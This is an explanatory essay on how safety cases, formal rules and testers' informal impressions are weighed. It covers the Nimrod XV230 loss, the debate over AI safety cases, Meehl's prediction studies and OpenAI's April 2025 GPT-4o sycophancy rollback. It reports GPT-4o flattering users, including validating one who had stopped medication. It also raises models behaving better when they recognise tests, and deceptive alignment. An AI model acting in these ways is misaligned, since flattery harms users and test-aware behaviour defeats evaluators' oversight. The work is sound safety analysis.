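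Even a successful challenge may change little, because experts judge how much of the diagram a defeat affects. In one of the standard's examples, counter-evidence defeats one of a goal's three supporting goals, but the main goal remains valid with weaker support. A finished safety case may also contain defeaters that the company has accepted as residual doubts. The new symbols therefore let the company include the tester's evidence and still decide that other evidence outweighs it.

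### Removing reasons for doubt

In *eliminative argumentation*, a team gains confidence by deliberately searching for reasons for doubt, called defeaters, and removing them, not just by collecting more favourable results. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, who proposed this search, trace the principle to Francis Bacon.

A defeater can cast doubt on a claim, the evidence for it or the inference from the evidence to the claim. Take the claim that the model doesn't reveal private data. A customer may already have extracted some, which would contradict the claim. The program that recorded the tests may have missed some leaks, which would make the evidence unreliable. Or the model may have recognised the attempts to extract data as tests and behaved better than usual, so that even accurate results would not support the claim. Another 5,000 attempts of the same kind would not reduce this last doubt,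 but disguising the attempts as ordinary conversations would address it.

The tester's unease can go on the list of doubts before anyone knows what caused it, but the team still has to decide what would remove the doubt. It could give three colleagues unlabelled answers from the new model and three earlier models, and ask each colleague to pick the most evasive model. If they were guessing, the chance that all three would pick the new model is 1 in 64, so the team would investigate if they all did. If their choices were scattered, the tester's report would be weaker evidence, although she might have noticed something that takes two days to see.

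Goodenough and colleagues measure confidence by counting how many of the known doubts a team has removed, so a team can score higher by listing fewer doubts. A team that thinks of two doubts and removes both gets a perfect score, while one that thinks of ten and removes eight scores lower, although it may understand its system better. Like the other numerical confidence scores, the count is a poor basis for comparing teams.

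### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Helmand in Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, then exploded. All 14 people aboard died. Leaking fuel had reached a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not get to and that had no automatic fire suppression. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss and reported his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

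The Nimrod already had a safety case. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew it up with the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser, according to an extract from the review in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. In his speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the work took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session.

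The review's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, states that BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", though the two groups may overlap. The framework had a place for the hazard that destroyed XV230, but nobody had closed it off or mitigated it properly. The safety case also failed to address the lack of fire suppression in a bay where fuel and hot pipes were close together.

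They did so partly because they assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", having flown successfully for 30 years. Like the shuttle's 24 successful flights, that record was weaker evidence than it seemed. A fault that has a 3 per cent chance each year of destroying an aircraft in a fleet has a 40 per cent chance of destroying none in 30 years. Conditions had also changed, because the RAF had been using its Nimrods more heavily since the late 1990s and the ageing aircraft were harder to maintain. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not caused alarm, which Haddon-Cave describes as the "normalization of deviance", meaning that people had come to accept a fault as normal. NASA's managers had come to accept eroded O-rings in much the same way.

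None of the Nimrod crews or engineers at their base, RAF Kinloss, helped draw up the safety case, and very few knew it existed. An engineer there who was worried about fuel leaks could hardly have challenged the safety case without knowing about it.

### Attitude, process or notation

Haddon-Cave blamed attitude first, then process, and barely blamed notation. In the executive summary, he wrote that a "general malaise" had fatally undermined the safety case. People who already believed the aircraft was safe treated the work as a paperwork exercise. He also criticised BAE Systems for planning and managing the work poorly and cutting corners.

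Haddon-Cave criticised diagrams in a list of twelve shortcomings of military safety cases in general. He wrote that consultants who might never have visited the aircraft produced huge quantities of paper, including "outsized" GSN charts. In his 2017 speech he warned that the top goal in a GSN chart is usually that the system is safe, so an author may start from that answer and work backwards. He also warned that the charts can become too complicated to understand, and said he had seen some that were yards long.

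Tim Kelly, the York engineer whose doctoral thesis set out the standard method for developing GSN arguments, gave similar warnings in an article that Haddon-Cave recommended. One of his examples is the goal "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated", which refers the reader to a hazard log where the real position is less simple. That goal, drawn above the Nimrod's hazard log, would have made the diagram look complete although 40 per cent of the hazards were still open.

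Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases, which he later called "invaluable", but changing how people produce them. He said the armed services and their regulator should write them instead of paying industry to do so, and that front-line operators and maintainers should have a major role. He wanted the documents to be short, easy to understand and renamed "risk cases", to focus attention on managing risk instead of assuming safety. In *Nimrod Review*, a December 2009 statement, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. But according to Feakins and colleagues, the ministry has since considered and rejected risk cases.

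Many of his complaints were not new. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard that outside consultants wrote ineffective safety cases and that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what happened in practice. Senior railway executives told the inquiry that they had been surprised by how valuable their employees' contributions were, which suggests that nobody had asked for them before.

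### Little evidence on notation

There is little experimental evidence on whether one notation is better than another. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) describes an experiment on whether notation influences how people structure their arguments. Such an effect would not show which notation helps people notice a missing hazard. To test that, researchers could plant faults in one argument, give it to separate groups of reviewers in GSN, CAE or ordinary prose, and count the faults each group finds.

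The evidence for safety cases as a whole is not much better. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out that for most safety activities, nobody has established whether they work or are worth their cost. Major accidents are too rare for a simple comparison of accident rates to settle the question.

### Leveson's objection and the replies

Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, argues that safety cases encourage people to overlook evidence of danger. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she defines a safety case as "an argument for why the system is safe". *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports a conclusion already chosen, among the problems she identifies. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*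 describes the result as a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time making it safe.

Leveson prefers regulators to require specific procedures. In *NYTimes* (2014), a message to an engineers' mailing list about a newspaper article, she argued that following a required process is not subject to confirmation bias, because the developer doesn't choose which information to give the regulator. A required process makes it harder for a developer to leave out an inconvenient result. But the people who designed the process may already have left something out, as NASA did when it wrote launch rules that omitted the boosters' surface temperature.

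Others on the list disputed the psychology. Ladkin (2014), in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, thought much less of it applied to system safety than people had suggested. Another excerpt from the discussion, also titled *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, argues that assessors read similar documents under either certification system, so any bias should affect them equally. This is a fair point about assessors, but Leveson's argument was mainly about the people who select the evidence.

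*Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* is the most detailed reply. Wilkinson had regulated Britain's offshore oil industry and helped to design Australia's offshore safety regulator, so he was defending a system he had helped to build. He accepted the danger of confirmation bias but argued that a strong regulator counters it by challenging the safety case rigorously. He thought Leveson had relied too heavily on Nimrod, which he considered a seriously flawed example. He also found no support for her statement that industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates.

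Wilkinson cited a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that Britain's offshore safety case rules had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before. If the review is right, writing a safety case can uncover hazards even when the author hopes to show that the operation is safe.

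His answer about regulators is weaker, because a regulator can challenge only what it knows about. The Nimrod's safety case failed even with an independent adviser. Outsiders are more likely to find a missing hazard if they can talk to the people who operate the system, as Haddon-Cave recommended. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases, dismiss some criticisms of the method but accept that the risk of confirmation bias deserves consideration.

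### The dispute over AI safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of safety cases for the most capable AI systems by pointing to their use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Greenblatt (2025) objected to making safety cases the main way for AI companies to explain their risks. He argued that asking researchers to show why a model is safe would have "bad epistemic effects", meaning it would make them worse at finding the truth.

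His argument relies on a prediction that a developer unable to make a good safety case would very probably carry on anyway and press its staff to make the company look good. He thinks employees would then be less likely to look for evidence of danger. He would rather have developers publish risk reports that gather the strongest evidence on both sides, including incidents, interviews with employees and cases where nobody can rule out a risk. He concedes that a company could also pressure the people writing a risk report.

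Greenblatt also raises the best objection to his own proposal. A safety case requires the developer to show that its system is safe, whereas a company writing a risk report can avoid looking for trouble and then point out that there is no compelling evidence of danger. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but he doubts that a bad safety case would lead anyone to take strong action.

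In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues replied that he was criticising a poor version of the method. They argue that in established safety engineering, a safety case brings together evidence about risks throughout a system's life. Engineers identify hazards, remove those they can, reduce the rest and record who accepts the remaining risk. AI researchers had kept the name but dropped much of this work. They concentrated on whether a finished model was safe to deploy, and often judged that it was because tests had found nothing wrong. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not just because it passed its tests. If AI researchers leave out these methods, the record of safety cases in other industries gives little reason to expect theirs to succeed.

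Feakins and colleagues' criticism of hazard analysis is relevant to informal evidence. One influential paper on AI safety cases considers only catastrophes, which it defines as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask when a known hazard, such as giving a system the wrong goal, becomes serious enough to count. They mention sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, which could cause psychological harm without causing a catastrophe. A safety case limited to catastrophes would exclude an accurate complaint about sycophancy.

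They also fault the notation in some AI safety cases. In one CAE example, evidence directly supports the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument between them. They are right that CAE needs an argument there, but GSN allows a solution to support a goal directly, so the same gap could appear in a correct GSN diagram. More seriously, tests could hardly establish that a system poses *no* risk of a new kind of attack.

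Feakins and colleagues drew their own example in GSN. Its top goal is that the AI system doesn't lead to catastrophic impact. The two hazards it covers are deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each hazard, the diagram includes controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, which is much broader than testing a finished model. But the argument still works down from a claim of safety to evidence that each hazard is under control, so it does little to address Greenblatt's worry about people who set out to argue for safety.

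AI also makes some of the traditional work harder. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it, and that a company using another firm's model may not control when that model changes. An early hazard list will therefore be incomplete, and the team will have to keep revising it. Their classification of evidence for AI safety cases includes expert judgement and operational data, so the tester's notes and users' complaints would at least count as evidence.

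Feakins and colleagues are probably right about what a good safety case requires, but Greenblatt may still be right about what AI companies would produce. The Nimrod example supports both views. The crews knew how people used the aircraft, and a safety case that drew on their knowledge throughout its life might have dealt with the fatal hazard. But the Nimrod's safety case did include a list of hazards, and it came from a field with long experience of the method. The people responsible still failed to finish the work because they assumed they already knew the aircraft was safe. Asking AI developers to add hazard analysis would not remove that reason for leaving the work unfinished.

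Neither side cites an experiment that compares the two approaches. Researchers could give similar teams a model with hidden faults, ask some for a safety case and others for a risk report, and see which group found more of the faults. Until someone does this, the better choice probably depends on who can stop a release. If a regulator or an independent committee can refuse permission, a safety case has the advantage that missing evidence counts against the developer. If the company will release the model whatever is in the document, outsiders seem more likely to learn about the danger from a risk report.

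Developers can also combine the two. Anthropic has published a risk report, which is 104 pages long according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and Greenblatt suggests that such reports might include a safety case for others to criticise. The tester could then describe her unease in an interview and challenge the assumption that the hazard list is complete, but neither step would require the company to delay the release.

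## Experiments that compare judgement with formal rules

Whether a company writes a safety case or a risk report, someone has to combine the tester's account, the test scores and the users' complaints, either by their own judgement or by a rule fixed beforehand. According to *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025), researchers have compared the two methods since studies of parole in the 1920s. Their results are the strongest evidence for formal discipline, because the researchers could check predictions against what later happened.

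### The same facts, combined in two ways

In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, asked whether experts or formulas predict better from the same information. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005) credits him with making the question central to applied psychology. Suppose a parole board knows a prisoner's age, offence and earlier convictions. In *clinical* prediction, the members read the file, perhaps discuss it, and form a view. In *statistical* or mechanical prediction, a clerk puts the same facts into a formula, and any other clerk would get the same answer.

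*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines judgement and formal rules as two ways of combining information, whatever its source. A formula can include an interviewer's rating, and one early formula did use impressionistic ratings. A company that preferred formulas would therefore have no reason to discard the tester's report. It could ask her for a rating and let the formula determine how much it counts.

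Meehl had only about 20 comparisons to work with in 1954. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) analysed 136 studies of human health and behaviour. On average, the rules were about 10 per cent more accurate than the experts. Depending on the analysis, the rules did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, and the experts in only 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, neither did substantially better.

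More experienced judges did not close the gap with formal rules, and experts did relatively worse when they had interviews. These results should worry anyone who wants to give informal evidence more influence. An interview can reveal things that no form records, but Good's theorem guarantees a benefit only if people weigh the new evidence correctly, and these experts apparently didn't.

### Weights that nobody fitted

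Statisticians usually use past cases to work out how much each fact in a formula should count. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that much cruder formulas also beat experts. The table gives four of the paper's comparisons. Each figure is a correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

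| What was predicted | Judges | Formula imitating each judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tried on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in patients | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty's later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

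The researchers decided in advance whether each fact counted for or against, so only the sizes of the random weights were random. These weights still beat the average judge in every row. Equal weights did even better, and beat the fitted weights in every row except the first. The study in that row had 861 patients and 11 test scores, while the studies of grades had only 90 students and ten measures. Dawes advises having 15 or 20 cases for each fact in the formula before expecting fitted weights to beat equal ones.

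The exact weights matter little as long as each fact counts in the right direction. If two facts are unrelated, a formula that counts the first double and another that counts the second double still give results that correlate at 0.80.

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. The judges were an admissions committee, and their figure of 0.19 is based on 23 of the 111 students. All the students had been admitted, so nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done. Similarly, a company doesn't know how the models it never releases would have done in use.

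### Good observers, poor calculators

Dawes's explanation is that experts are much better at choosing and recording facts than at combining them. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They recorded features of each sample and then rated the overall severity. The ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival.

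The release committee could divide the work in a similar way. The tester would record specific observations, such as how often the model changed the subject, and a rule would combine these with the test scores.

Equal weights may seem a strange recommendation, since they buried the tester's low score when the company averaged twenty assessments. But Dawes first standardises each fact, by measuring how far it lies from its average compared with its usual spread. He calls it nonsensical to add exam scores to grades without doing this. How much the facts overlap also matters. For M standardised facts that have an average correlation of c with one another, his formula gives:

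correlation of the total with the outcome = sum of the separate correlations / √(M + M(M − 1)c)

When three facts each correlate 0.3 with the outcome, their total correlates 0.52 with it if the facts are uncorrelated with one another, but only 0.37 if they correlate 0.5 with one another.

Now suppose that the nineteen automated tests correlate 0.9 with one another and not at all with the tester's score, and that each of the twenty assessments correlates 0.3 with how well a model turns out. The total of the twenty correlates 0.33 with the outcome, hardly better than a single test. If the company merges the nineteen tests into one standardised score and gives it the same weight as the tester's, the correlation rises to 0.44. The company should therefore give equal weight to each kind of evidence rather than to each item on the form.

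### The same judge, asked twice

The formulas that imitated judges may have outperformed the judges because a formula always gives the same answer to the same facts. When Cyra and Górski (2011) calibrated their scoring method in *Support for Argument Structures Review and Assessment*, they found that people judging safety arguments are less consistent.

The participants were 31 master's students in information technology who had attended a two-hour lecture on such arguments. Each student received five short arguments, each with ten sets of ratings for its premises. For every set, the student judged how acceptable the conclusion was on a four-category scale and rated their confidence in that judgement on a six-category scale. Each student later repeated ten of the fifty judgements.

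The repeated judgements typically differed from the originals by 0.62 to 1.03 categories, depending on the scale and the type of argument. If the categories are evenly spaced, that is 17 to 29 per cent of the scale. The true inconsistency may be greater, because Cyra and Górski excluded some students for giving answers that seemed plainly unreasonable. They analysed only 24 of the students' questionnaires.

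The formulas' answers differed from the students' by 0.66 to 1.10 categories, about as much as the students differed from themselves. Graydon and Holloway call these results encouraging but have several reservations. Cyra and Górski seem to have tested their formulas on the same answers they had used to calibrate them. A few students and five arguments of each type may not represent safety professionals and the arguments they assess.

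Graydon and Holloway also point out that people may generally misjudge such arguments. This is the most serious reservation, because nobody knew whether the arguments' conclusions were true. Meehl's studies compared predictions with outcomes, whereas in this experiment a formula that reproduced everyone's mistakes would have scored perfectly. The experiment is therefore better evidence about reviewers than about formulas. A company that asks one reviewer for one rating can't tell how different the reviewer's rating would have been a week later.

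### Developers who felt faster

People can also agree with one another and be wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run that year by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen experienced software developers completed 246 tasks in large projects that they had worked on for five years on average. The developers chose the tasks, and the researchers then decided at random whether they could use AI tools for each one.

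Before the trial, the developers expected the AI tools to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they believed the tools had cut it by 20 per cent, but tasks had taken 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. The trial was small, and the true slowdown could have been anywhere from 2 to 39 per cent, but even at the low end the developers would have been wrong to believe the tools had saved them time.

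The tools date from early 2025, so the trial is weak evidence of what AI can do now, but it is useful here as a test of impressions. The task times came from the developers' own logs, so the researchers were comparing two kinds of report from the same people, a log of each task and an overall impression at the end. Like the doctors who examined biopsies, the developers recorded the details well enough for a rule to use, but made mistakes when they combined those details into an overall judgement.

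The developers were also quite good at forecasting how long each task would take, and their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. A likely reason is that developers find out how long a task took whenever they finish one, but they almost never do the same task both with and without AI. Similarly, the tester's impressions deserve more trust if she has found out which earlier models turned out badly.

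METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18 per cent for developers who had taken part in the first trial and by 4 per cent for new ones, although a slowdown remained possible for both groups. METR considers these estimates unreliable. In surveys, 30 to 50 per cent of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. The trial therefore probably missed many of the tasks that AI speeds up most, and METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before.

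In this case, informal evidence corrected a randomised trial. METR still distrusted the developers' estimates of their own speedup, but it believed their accounts of what they had done. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Statistics calculated from the submitted tasks could not have shown which tasks were missing.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself described a case in which people should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90 per cent probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would keep the 90 per cent estimate, because the formula has no term for broken legs, which are too rare for anyone to have included.

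The exception is narrow because a broken leg is easy to verify and is enough on its own to settle this prediction. The report from the nurse who confuses the 1 and the 7 on an infusion pump comes close to that standard, since anyone can look at the display in dim light and see the problem. The tester's unease does not yet meet it, because her colleagues can't check it directly and a sound model might have given her the same impression.

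Experts allowed to overrule a formula can easily do so too often. Suppose a formula gets 80 out of 100 yes-or-no predictions right, and one of its 20 mistakes involves a broken leg. An expert who overrules it only in that case gets 81 right. An expert who also overrules it in ten ordinary cases, chosen no better than at random, spoils about eight correct predictions and fixes about two wrong ones, and so gets only about 75 right.

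However, that calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. In the earlier release example, releasing a good model was worth 1, releasing a bad one −5 and holding a model back 0. If experts may overrule the formula only to hold a model back, each needless hold loses 1 and each justified hold avoids a loss of 5. Their interventions then improve the outcome on average as long as there are fewer than five false alarms for every real fault. A company can therefore allow exceptions that stop a launch much more readily than exceptions that permit one.

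### When there are no outcomes to learn from

Recht notes that Meehl's problems require a small set of possible outcomes and machine-readable data. Parole decisions and students' grades fit that description well, but rare failures of a complex system do not.

The first difficulty is that the tester has too few cases. Dawes's guideline implies that a formula using four facts needs 60 to 80 past models with known outcomes before fitted weights are likely to beat equal ones. The tester has worked with twelve, only two of them bad. The studies of prediction often had plenty of failures to learn from. In one that Dawes describes, 43 bank loan officers had to predict which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They classified 74 per cent of the firms correctly on average, while a rule using only the ratio of assets to liabilities classified 80 per cent correctly. If only one system in a hundred fails,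 a rule that always predicts safety is right 99 per cent of the time and never catches a failure. Higher average accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a rule will catch rare disasters.

Equal weights can help even when there is no outcome data. In 1974 the police in Denver wanted a bullet that was more likely to stop someone from shooting back, and opponents said the proposed bullet would cause worse injuries. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what mattered to them, and had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on each point. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman used equal ones. They found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the one in use and was less likely to injure them seriously, and the city council accepted it.

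Much of that success came from separating the questions. Dawes notes that all but eight bullets were inferior to some other bullet, so any sensible weighting would have picked one of the eight. A release committee could likewise agree on its list of hazards and have a different expert rate the model on each one. But the committee has to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, while Denver had to choose the best of several bullets. Adding up ratings can rank models without showing that any of them is acceptable.

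When a failure is new, the relevant fact may not be on anyone's list of things to check. A tester who says only that a model feels slightly off, as some of OpenAI's testers said of GPT-4o in April 2025, may be reacting to such a fact. Dawes writes that a formula cannot replace the expert in deciding what to look for. He compares this skill to that of a chess grandmaster, who considers no more moves than a lesser expert but knows which ones to consider.

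Researchers gave judges and formulas the same facts and scored both on outcomes defined in advance. The experiments therefore do not measure how good safety experts are at noticing a fact that is missing from the file or a kind of failure that nobody had thought to record.

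## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Some of OpenAI's expert testers may have noticed a fact of that kind in April 2025, when they tried an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. They said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, found that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and withdrew it within days. On 2 May the company published an unusually frank account of the decision.

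### What the review could stop

OpenAI put each new version through four kinds of check. In offline evaluations, the model was given prepared tasks before any user saw it. In spot checks, which staff called "vibe checks", in-house experts spent a long time talking to it. These experts knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, but the company also relied on their taste. Safety evaluations focused mainly on harm a malicious user could do with the model. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave a small number of users the new version and compared their responses with those of other users.

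OpenAI describes only the safety evaluations as "blocking", meaning a bad result could stop a launch. It also tested for deception and hallucination, a model's tendency to make up facts, but used those results more to track progress than to block a launch. It had no launch test for sycophancy, although sycophancy went against its Model Spec.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers made many candidate versions of the update and A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. Users preferred the answers from the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back the next day.

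| Check | What it covered | Described as blocking? | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, usefulness | No | Generally good |
| Spot checks | How the model felt in conversation | No | Some testers thought it slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly malicious use, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Yes | Among the best candidates |
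| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | No | Favourable |

### How flattery got into the training

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. For this update, engineers added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

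Some invented scores show how this could happen. A user asks about a poor business plan. A frank answer scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.8. If user ratings count for a quarter of the total, the frank answer has the higher total, 0.65 to 0.575, but if they count for half, the flattering answer does, 0.65 to 0.60.

The same arithmetic may explain why nobody noticed the problem earlier. OpenAI tests many small changes separately before combining them, and each of these had looked beneficial on its own. If two changes each move a quarter of the weight to signals that favour flattery, the frank answer still scores higher after either change alone, but the flattering answer scores higher after both.

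In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) adds that reinforcement learning with several rewards will increase whichever is easiest to increase. He also wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up. Users usually click thumbs-down because an answer annoyed them, but they may click thumbs-up only because it pleased them.

### Launch and reversal

OpenAI said it had to decide whether to withhold an update with good results in evaluations and A/B tests "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because the users who had tried the model liked it. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day.

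Complaints followed at once. When a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects more worrying reports, including one of a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking their truth.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and said the testers had been picking up on a problem that its other measurements missed.

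The rollback didn't restore a sound model either. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to a version from late March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. An A/B test compares a new version with the current one, so it would not have revealed a fault that both shared. In March, Altman and other leaders had already received many puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. He asked colleagues to look into it, but the company's investigations team was searching conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, not for psychological distress.

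### What the testers' report justified

Accounts of what the testers reported differ. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. A member of that team said that HH felt off, and the article describes HH as too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate users in over-the-top language.

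Both versions could be true if the discussion on Slack never became a formal finding. But if the employees are right, the testers had named a specific fault that the company's rules prohibited, and the case for holding the model back was much stronger than OpenAI suggested in its post.

By OpenAI's account, the case for stopping the release was weak at the time. How much weight a tester's warning deserves depends on how accurate their past warnings were, and OpenAI has not published that record. GPT-4o had received five major updates in about a year, and OpenAI's post doesn't include how often testers had felt uneasy about the others. Lambert writes that strange models are common and that it can be very hard to work out what is off about one. If testers complain about most versions, their description of this one as "slightly off" is little evidence of a problem.

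Even a weak flag can justify a search for the cause. Take the payoffs used earlier, where releasing a good model is worth 1, releasing a bad one −5 and holding one back 0. Suppose the testers' unease raises the probability of a serious fault to 15 per cent. Releasing is then worth 0.85 − 0.75, or 0.10, so the company should release if it has to decide immediately. If a few days of investigation would expose half of all serious faults without raising false alarms, investigating first would raise the value to 0.475. The delay is then worthwhile unless it loses the company more than 0.375, over a third of the value of releasing a good model.

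OpenAI could have shown testers unlabeled answers from the old and new versions to the same requests for advice or criticism, and asked them what had changed. Its post doesn't mention this option. It describes a choice between launching the update and withholding it, which made the testers' evidence look much too weak to justify withholding it.

Sycophancy would have been an obvious thing to test for. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and the company was researching mirroring and emotional reliance, though neither line of research was part of the launch process. Its competitor Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and Georgetown Law lists two public sets of test questions. Those tests might still have missed the problem, because much of the early research concerned models that echo a user's stated opinions, and the updated GPT-4o also praised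 people and encouraged their impulses.

### Why users' approval was poor evidence

A favourable A/B result is good evidence that people enjoy using a model, but poor evidence that the model isn't sycophantic, because sycophancy produces approval. Suppose 10 per cent of updates are sycophantic, and 80 per cent of those win their A/B tests, compared with 60 per cent of sound updates. A win then raises the probability that an update is sycophantic from 10 to about 13 per cent. OpenAI overruled its testers because of a favourable A/B result, but that result should have made it slightly more worried about sycophancy.

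The A/B test was also not independent of the training. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test counted the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to win approval without becoming more helpful would do well in both the training and the test.

Later research supports this suspicion. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, describes a study that Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford published in *Science* in March 2026, which included experiments with 2,405 people. After one conversation with a sycophantic AI, people were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make up. They also trusted that AI more and were keener to use it again. If OpenAI's A/B users reacted similarly, a harmful change would have looked like an improvement in the results.

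Daily return is ambiguous too, because people may use ChatGPT more without benefiting more. OpenAI says it pays attention to whether users come back because that shows ChatGPT is useful. But when its researchers and a team from MIT followed 981 people for a month, those with the worst mental and social outcomes were on average the heaviest users. This doesn't prove that heavy use is harmful, since lonely people may use chatbots more.

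Lambert quotes a rule from Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos: "When the data and the anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right." As a general rule, this is hard to reconcile with Meehl's studies, in which formulas usually did at least as well as experts. Bezos's explanation is more useful. He thinks that when the two disagree, people are usually measuring the wrong thing, as happened here.

Commercial pressure may also have played a part. Lambert thinks the update was a simple error of training and evaluation, and says the people who train models' behaviour don't think at all about keeping users hooked. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the product team, whose head oversaw the update, had come to treat the rate at which users returned as an important measure. These accounts concern different people, so they don't necessarily conflict. It's possible that the engineers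 didn't want to make ChatGPT more habit-forming and that the company still selected a version that was.

### What OpenAI promised

The post of 2 May made several commitments:

- to treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, and to block on proxy measurements or qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good;
- to give spot checks and interactive testing more weight in the final decision;
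- to let interested users try some models in an "alpha" phase before launch;
- to improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, including by adding tests for sycophancy;
- to announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

The first matters most because it changes the decision rule. Under the old process, testers could report anything but could not stop a launch. Under the new rule, their impressions can stop one, but the rule does not specify how strong a qualitative signal must be or who decides. Georgetown Law asked similar questions about the April launch, including who had authorised it and what score a model needed for release.

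### What is known of the promises since

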